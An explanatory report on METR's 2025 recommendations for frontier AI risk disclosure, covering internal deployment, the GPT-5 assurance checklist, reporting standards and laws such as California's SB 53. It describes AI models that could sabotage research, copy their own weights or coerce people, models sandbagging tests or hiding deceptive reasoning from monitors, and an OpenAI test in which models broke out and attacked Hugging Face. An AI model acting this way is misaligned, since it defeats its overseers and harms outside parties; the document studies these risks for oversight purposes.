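# METR's 2025 recommendations on what frontier AI developers should disclose about risks

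## Why did METR want AI developers to disclose more about risks?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems. Its researchers study AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. They want to know whether the developers of these agents, in METR's words, "are on track to lose control of them", meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop them. In several documents from 2025, METR argued that developers should tell outsiders more about their models' capabilities, risks and safeguards, including those of models that no customer had yet used.

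Frontier developers train models at or near the current limit of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR helped to start this practice with a 2023 proposal for "responsible scaling policies", and by February 2025 it could list frameworks from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Developers usually also publish a system card with each new model, reporting its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, covers harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), invented facts and bias, and gives the results of attacks by outside testers. Outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's claims, such as METR, are called third-party evaluators.

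Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview internal for at least six weeks. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) limits it to systems available only to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too.

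### How METR works with developers

Typically, a developer gives METR access to a model before release, and METR runs its own tests and publishes a report. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists such evaluations going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It also lists tests of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that METR ran without the companies' involvement. Sometimes a developer also supplies information. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

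METR takes no payment for evaluations and no funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept model access and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units developers use to measure model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore still depends on developers, since one that dislikes a finding can withhold access the next time. Some of the policies METR recommends would also give it more access, so it has an interest in their adoption.

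Access to developers' models comes with confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on an evaluation may see what the model produces, and METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. These rules make private testing possible, but they also mean that people outside learn nothing from a private test until someone publishes the results.

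### The January 2025 argument

METR explained its reasons on 17 January 2025 in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. In it, METR criticized safety frameworks and evaluators, including itself, for concentrating on testing models before the public could use them.

METR began with products for which testing before sale works. Cars go through crash tests, toys are checked for choking hazards, and medical devices go through clinical trials. These products mainly endanger their users, who aren't exposed to them until they go on sale, so testing them before then is early enough. This also applies to AI to the extent that harm comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

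A powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, even before the company releases it. For example, thieves who copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it for their own ends, and testing the model before release does little to stop them. METR added in a footnote that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or no longer using it internally, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

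Employees might also misuse a model for their own ideological or practical ends, and METR thought that society would probably not want a few individuals secretly deciding how to use very powerful systems. The model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR suggested that such a model could sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and that some of this might begin during training. A test just before release would be too late to guard against any of these risks. METR compared the situation to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where security duties apply long before anyone uses the results.

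In January 2025, METR argued that an unreleased model could harm outsiders, but it cited no incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish. One of the models had not been released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, which bears out METR's claim.

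Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. METR's argument about theft still holds, because it depends only on the possibility that a model could be stolen before release. It would not support a claim that keeping a model internal makes theft more likely, and METR itself conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection.

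METR argued that developers who build models in secret and announce them at release put the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". It held that the public deserves to know what developers are doing to reduce the risks they impose, and that independent experts should scrutinise those measures. METR added that even without accidents or crime, very capable models might give their developers immense power or change society radically, and that people should be able to give input or prepare.

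Besides more disclosure, METR asked developers to test models earlier (at the latest before widespread internal use), forecast what future models will be able to do, and improve security and internal monitoring. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, though insufficient by itself.

### What each reason would justify disclosing

The January post's reasons for disclosure include a right to know, the need for time to prepare and the value of outside checking. It doesn't distinguish between them, though each calls for giving different information to different readers.

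Everyone who bears the risk has a right to know about it, so a developer can satisfy that right only by disclosing publicly. This requires fairly little detail. People need to know that a company is building or using a model with dangerous abilities, what kinds of harm are possible, and which rules the company has set itself, but they do not need the test questions or the layout of the security system. Publishing this information ends the secrecy that METR objected to, but it does not mean the public has consented or settle whether a company may impose the risk at all. A resident who reads about a hazardous plant next door still has no say over whether it runs.

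People can prepare for a new AI capability only if they hear about it in time. METR's example was an image generator without the usual safeguards that could produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who don't know such a tool exists may fall for suspicious pictures they would otherwise distrust. Anyone can be fooled, so the whole public should be told. With other capabilities, only a few people can act on the news, and many could abuse the details. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives the example of a model that can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, which biosecurity experts and government officials would need to hear about immediately. A system card published on launch day would give them no time to prepare before the release. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the people who most urgently needed information were that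 company's defenders. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had carried it out.

Outside checking requires the most detailed disclosure but can work with the smallest audience. To judge a safety claim, an expert needs the methods and full results of the tests, and sometimes access to the model. Transformer reported that one independent analyst, working from the tests OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model, could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk". Worse, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. More disclosure would solve only part of the problem because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, a developer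 could understate the risks of an internal model in a report that no outsider can verify.

In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment to the White House science office dated 15 March, METR argued that the US government needs visibility into the most advanced AI development, whatever its policy goals. METR also wanted neutral third parties to verify companies' claims if the stakes rose much further. METR's president made a similar argument in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), telling senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

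### Where transparency conflicts with security

METR did not ask developers to share everything. It conceded in its January post that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security", and it drew on a practice from computer security. Researchers who find a zero-day, a software flaw with no fix yet, commonly tell the software's maker privately and publish later, once users can protect themselves. METR wrote that responsible disclosure likewise need not mean immediately announcing what a model can do or will soon be able to do.

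The comparison justifies delay, but it leaves open who should be told first and how long the delay should last. A software flaw is reported first to the maker, and the wait ends when the flaw is fixed. There may be no equivalent recipient or end point for a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer already knows about the problem, the people who could strengthen defences work elsewhere, and no patch will remove the knowledge from a stolen copy. METR's post specifies neither a first recipient nor a deadline, so a developer could cite it in good faith to justify a delay of weeks or of years.

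Later writers have been more specific about what should stay private. Delaney and colleagues would put measures against insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, since a description of access controls and staff vetting could guide a malicious employee. They add that developers deciding what to redact before publication should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report too. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer can usually safely describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but that details of the monitors and filters that catch violations could expose weak points. They also see drawbacks unrelated to attackers. News that a rival has shifted computing power to internal research could speed up a race, and a company that must publish what it finds may investigate itself less thoroughly.

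### Publication, or a report to a regulator?

A confidential report to a regulator would address many of METR's reasons for disclosure. Officials can prepare defences and hire experts to check claims while keeping the information secret. The comparison with pathogens also gives some support to this approach. Stix and colleagues reviewed how other industries handle biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and recommended "targeted transparency", in which a developer shares capabilities, test results and safety measures with selected stakeholders such as cleared staff and government agencies.

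A confidential report to a regulator does not satisfy the right to know, at least for people who do not accept that a regulator may know on their behalf. Telling only the regulator also presupposed a regulator with the power to ask for information and the skill to judge it. In early 2025, according to METR's March comment, American developers had broad latitude to set their own safety plans and to decide when they were satisfied with them. Publication also allows checking by critics whom neither the developer nor the government chose, such as the analyst who puzzled over o1-preview.

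The argument therefore supports publishing an outline that covers the dangerous capabilities a developer has found, once disclosure is safe, its rules for handling them, and its overall judgement of the risk. Details of safeguards and dangerous tests should go to regulators and evaluators instead. METR's March comment is consistent with this division, as it suggested public transparency requirements such as "(partial) disclosure" of test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar division in the commitments companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, which combine public transparency with further detail for trusted actors, including home governments.

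Charnock and colleagues expect that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, developers will decide what to publish and what to share privately. That leaves the choice with the companies that have the most to lose from disclosing unflattering facts. A commenter under the Transformer article complained that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked for mechanisms that would work under confidentiality agreements without driving models into secrecy.

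METR returned to the subject through the year. METR's *Updates*, its index of posts, gives these dates for the main 2025 documents that bear on disclosure:

- 17 January: *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*
- 8 February: *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of company frameworks
- 15 March: *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, the comment to the White House science office
- 27 June: *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, with the one-line description "Current views on information relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk"
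- 23 October: *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review*, on METR's recommendations to OpenAI
- 28 October: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*
- 9 December: *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an update on what company frameworks share

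## What did METR ask developers to disclose, and to whom?

METR wanted developers to tell the public about their safety policies and at least some of their test results. It suggested that they tell the US government about the largest training runs, and it asked OpenAI to explain privately how the company had trained GPT-5. This account is based on other METR documents, not on the text of METR's June 2025 post about what companies should share.

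### Policies and test results

In its January post, METR called for policies on how a developer decides whether to scale up to a more powerful model, when it discloses dangerous capabilities, and how it limits the risks of internal use. Outsiders can hold a company to a policy once they have read it, but they usually can't see whether the company follows it, while employees often can. METR wanted whistleblower protections to back up the policies.

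In a March submission to the White House science office, METR suggested that the government consider requiring developers to publish some of their test results on two groups of "critical capabilities". The first group consists of capabilities that threaten people directly, such as helping to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks. The second consists of capabilities that make an AI system harder to control, such as working alone for long periods, automating AI research, or getting around the people who oversee it.

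In early 2025, each developer designed its own tests and chose its own danger threshold, which made results hard to compare. METR therefore wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to lead the writing of formal rules for how and when developers measure these capabilities. METR didn't say which results a developer could leave out of a partial disclosure, but it warned that tests on weapons would probably overlap with classified information, which is one reason not to publish everything.

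METR worded its recommendations cautiously. Most of its proposals to the White House begin with "consider", and it listed public disclosure among measures to prepare "as future circumstances may warrant". Accepting the whole submission would not have committed officials to requiring anything of developers that year.

### Notice to the government

In the same submission, METR proposed that developers notify the government when a training run passes a threshold of computing power or capability, set high enough to exclude the vast majority of AI projects. Officials would use the notices to learn which American systems were at the frontier, which METR considered basic preparation for any later policy. A threshold based on computing power can give early warning, because a company knows roughly how much a run will need before it starts. The company can measure the model's capabilities only once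 training is under way.

METR also wanted the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, to be able to review developers' risk plans and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe under stated assumptions. METR wanted the government to practice these reviews because it might need to review the largest models before companies built them if tests ever suggested that a disaster was close. But METR conceded that nobody could yet put a meaningful limit on the harm an advanced system might do, especially one working against its overseers. A reviewer could have found flaws in a company's plan without being able to certify that the model was safe.

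### Measuring how much research AI does

METR worried that AI systems would speed up the research that produces better AI systems, until developers could no longer manage the risks. To track this, it suggested asking leading developers how much of their research they had automated. As an example, it gave the ratio of research spending on computing power to spending on labour, which it called a "bellwether" for faster AI research. METR wanted companies to publish such data in a way that protected privacy, and federal business surveys to track automation in the wider economy.

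The figures below are invented. They show a developer's research spending in one year and three ways the next year might go.

| Invented case | Computing power | Labour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $800 million | $400 million | 2 |
| Year 2: AI agents take over most of the coding | $2,400 million | $400 million | 6 |
| Year 2: people work as before but train a far larger model | $2,400 million | $400 million | 6 |
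| Year 2: AI agents take over most of the coding, and researchers' pay triples | $2,400 million | $1,200 million | 2 |

An official who saw the ratio jump from 2 to 6 would have good reason to call the company, but couldn't tell from the ratio whether AI had taken over any research. In the last case, AI has taken over most of the coding and the ratio hasn't changed. Publishing the two amounts separately would reveal the pay rise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases with a ratio of 6. To tell those apart, the official would need to know how the company used its computing power.

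### What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows why an evaluator needs information that tests can't supply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. METR estimated that the model completes half of the software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 15 minutes. This "time horizon" could plausibly be anywhere from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. The time horizon of OpenAI's earlier model o3 was about 1 hour 30 minutes.

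A score like this can mislead because a capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on. METR therefore used an automated monitor to check the model's reasoning traces (the notes it writes to itself while working) from 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

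The absence of suspicious reasoning in a model's traces is reassuring only if training has not taught the model to leave it out. If OpenAI had penalised the model for writing down plans to deceive, the model might have stopped writing them down but still acted on them. METR could not rule this out with more tests, but OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

METR put such questions to OpenAI in the "assurance checklist". OpenAI's system card gives three assumptions that METR considered important, with a summary of what OpenAI said about each:

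- Training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning.
- The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or at sabotaging research. OpenAI said that the measured capabilities fitted the trend from growing training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume.
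- METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

From these answers, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to survive and copy itself outside human control. It expected this to hold for a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before release.

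OpenAI did not let METR publish everything. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the public report omitted further details and the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions changed neither METR's conclusions nor its tone. But readers see a summary of OpenAI's answers without the exact questions, so they can't judge whether OpenAI answered narrowly.

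METR used the checklist again in November 2025, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time it also asked about internal deployment, including whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions, and that the model did no security-critical work without some human oversight. METR first assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models for 60 days before release, then received confidential information from OpenAI that let it estimate this with more confidence.

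METR said it had not verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true. An evaluator in this position has better evidence than test scores alone, but its conclusion depends on the company's answers being true. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was more pessimistic about what testing before release could establish. It wrote that checking whether models were simply learning to evade monitoring would take "deep access to internal systems".

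### Standards for reports and for evaluators

METR's staff also helped write two general standards, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025*. STREAM covers what a developer should report about its tests, and AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outsiders test a model.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the first of these in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two of the eight authors worked at METR. STREAM's first version applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological dangers.

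If a system card reports only that a model scored 60% on a virology test, readers can't tell whether that is alarming. Under STREAM, the developer would also explain which threat the test relates to and what score would have indicated or ruled out a dangerous capability. It would give the number of questions and an example, describe how it graded the answers, and report how human experts did on the same test or explain why there was no such comparison. It would also name the exact version of the model and list which safeguards were switched on, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly, yet someone with a working jailbreak might still get the answers.

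Under STREAM, the developer would then interpret the results by stating its overall conclusion about risk, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. The developer should also say how much time it allowed for studying the results before deployment, which would show whether anyone had a realistic chance to act on them.

McCaslin and colleagues intended these details for the public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already share many of them privately with national AI safety institutes, and argues that publishing them more widely would let more experts suggest improvements. Where a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving it out of the public report, giving it to an independent third party, and publishing a statement from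 that party. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet it by thoroughly describing a bad test.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers what the developer gives the evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what it tests, how it tests and how it presents the results.

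How much access evaluators need is still disputed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AEF-1 lacks concrete criteria for when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They note that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5.

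It is also hard for evaluators to control how their results are presented. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR reported making no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and follows AEF-1, has a stricter written rule that developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something itself, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

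### A longer list for internal deployments

METR's 2025 documents asked developers for their policies on internal use and for one number, the spending ratio, that might indicate the scale of that use. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a much more detailed list of 15 questions about models that do privileged work inside a company. The questions cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would say whether its models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, which uses it forbids, and whether it has tried to make a model fool the monitors watching it.

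Since companies might not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues picked four questions that they thought offered the most benefit for the least trouble:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

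The last of these addresses METR's concern about automated research more directly than the spending ratio does. A company that lets AI change its training process without human review has handed part of its research over to AI, however much it spends on chips and staff. The share still needs careful interpretation, because an expert who approves hundreds of changes a day might catch very few problems.

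The list also contains a more detailed version of METR's ratio. A developer would report the share of its computing power for running models internally that goes to models doing privileged work. In the invented example, this could help distinguish a company whose AI agents had taken over the coding from one that had only trained a larger model. Charnock and colleagues left the figure out of their top four because they feared it would expose a company's research strategy and could speed up a race. They suggest publishing a rough summary instead, or giving the figure confidentially to a regulator or evaluator.

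They recommend a similar division for the rest of the list, with a general report for the public and a detailed private one. They want an update every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly, because internal models can change continuously without a release that would prompt a new system card. METR's March submission set no such schedule for developers.

METR's later guidance covers much more than the spending ratio. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate proposals for analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research.

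### Would disclosure discourage developers from looking?

A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Suppose its engineers suspect that an AI agent could evade the company's internal monitoring. The company might choose a superficial investigation that leaves it nothing to disclose, because a careful one could produce an embarrassing report. The public would then learn nothing, and the company would know less about its own weaknesses than if it had investigated in private.

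Charnock and colleagues raise this objection to publishing details of internal governance. They credit it to "METR, 2025", but they list two METR works from that year, so it is unclear which one they mean. They reply that outside reviewers can promise confidentiality, which protects the company's reputation and may make its staff more candid. They also think developers benefit from finding problems before they become serious incidents.

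I would expect confidentiality to work better with evaluators than with regulators.

Regulators may be able to punish a company for what they find, and Charnock and colleagues accept that private reporting can't stop officials from judging a company's practices inadequate.

Another remedy is to have developers explain how thoroughly they tested. The formal testing standards that METR proposed in March would make it harder for a company to skip a test because it feared the result. Charnock and colleagues' question about how a developer has stress-tested its safeguards has a similar effect, since a company that ran no tests would have to admit it or lie.

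## How much of this do company safety frameworks and laws now require?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. The comparison describes what the companies wrote, and METR notes that it doesn't represent METR's own recommendations.

All twelve frameworks explain how the company will limit harmful uses of its models, who will make sure staff follow the policy, and how the company will update it. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven say the company will try to bring out a model's full capabilities when testing it. A company that hasn't committed to this could run a weak test, report a reassuring score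 and still comply with its framework.

The companies differ most in what they promise to publish. In its framework, Anthropic promises to publish summaries of its capability and safeguard reports whenever it deploys a model, and to notify the US government if a model needs more than the company's baseline protections. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. Microsoft and Amazon also promise the public some information about their tests. Google DeepMind "aim[s]" to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. Magic, a smaller coding company, promises quarterly reports to its own board.

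Most of these promises take effect only when a company releases a model, whereas METR's January argument was about the period before release. OpenAI's framework requires it to assess powerful agents that it uses only internally, but the company promises to publish results only for "major deployments".

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had joined the 2024 Seoul summit's pledge to publish a safety framework but had not yet done so.

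### An outside rating of the frameworks

A framework alone doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but then released Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* as a limitation of their work, which rates only what companies promise.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower marks for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%.

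Scores this low partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best-rated passage on each criterion from its rivals. Most companies could therefore triple their score by adopting what others have already written.

The frameworks did comparatively well on sharing test results. Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. But Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A developer can therefore promise to be very open about its own tests while keeping a veto over what outside evaluators publish, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

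The companies did much worse on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. A complete statement gives both a harm and a probability. For example, a company could say that it will accept at most one chance in 100,000 per year that its model helps someone kill more than 1,000 people. None of the twelve companies wrote a statement like this. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22%.

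If a company publishes every test result but never says how much risk is too much, an outsider can't tell whether the results should have stopped the release.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. In another rating, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%, and Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments. Anthropic has also replaced its framework since they graded it.

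### California

California turned some of these voluntary promises into legal requirements with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, use outside evaluators, and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more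 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

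Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is the only recipient, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that carries out no assessment therefore has nothing to summarise. Its published framework must say how it assesses these risks, so it can't ignore them entirely, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that reporting duties of this kind reward companies for assessing risks less rigorously or not at all.

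The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a breach. A company that wrote "we may pause development" doesn't break a promise by continuing, so the penalty gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The law partly remedies this by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, so critics can see when a developer weakens its commitments.

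SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, as METR had wanted. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's wording closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet require companies to disclose anything. The largest practical difference is the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which will be 72 hours in New York and is 15 days in California, or 24 hours there if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

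The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test and covers more companies than California's law. It presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with the act. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

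Under the Code, officials see far more than the public does. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, which they update at least every six months for their most capable models. The report is close to the safety case that METR wanted American officials to practise reviewing. Companies publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Code therefore gives regulators much more information than California's law does, though it could give the public less.

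The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if nobody is hurt), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The European rules are weaker on internal use. Under the Code, signatories may continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they don't have to complete a full risk assessment until they are about to put the model on the market. A company could therefore use a model internally for months before the AI Office received a report on it.

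The table compares METR's main 2025 requests with these rules. "Public" means anyone can read the information, "confidential" means only officials can, and "absent" means the rules don't call for it. The frameworks column covers what companies promise in the passages METR compared.

| METR's request | Company frameworks | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, from 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
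| Policy on dangerous capabilities | Public | Public | Public | Confidential; public summary if necessary |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Public at some companies | Public summary | Public summary | Confidential; public summary if necessary |
| Policy on risks from internal use | Public at some companies | Public; assessments confidential | Public; assessments confidential | Confidential; public summary if necessary |
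| Notice of the largest training runs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Confidential |
| Government review of the full case for safety | Absent | Absent | Absent | Confidential |
| Ratio of research spending on computing power to labour | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### How California's law is working

SB 53 follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry this out.

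Ten months after the law took effect, they still considered some basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework needs to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also concluded that California, which has so far trusted companies more than it has checked their claims, needed more capacity to evaluate AI systems and had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

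At a legislative hearing in August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law's incident rules, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to the state.

The reason is the legal definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories, and that three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may have involved deception, and OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack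 on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk of catastrophe would be hardest to establish, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

They object, and I agree, that the law requires a report only if an event was deceptive and signalled a greater danger, which officials often can't tell until they have investigated it. Even when a developer must report, it has to provide little more than the date and a short description.

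Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outside groups have tried to check by comparing companies' conduct with their frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes another complaint the group made in September, which said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models.

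Neither complaint establishes that OpenAI broke the law. But the Midas Project could make them only because OpenAI had published a framework, which is some evidence that public disclosure helps outsiders check a company. Officials can demand more information than a company publishes. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

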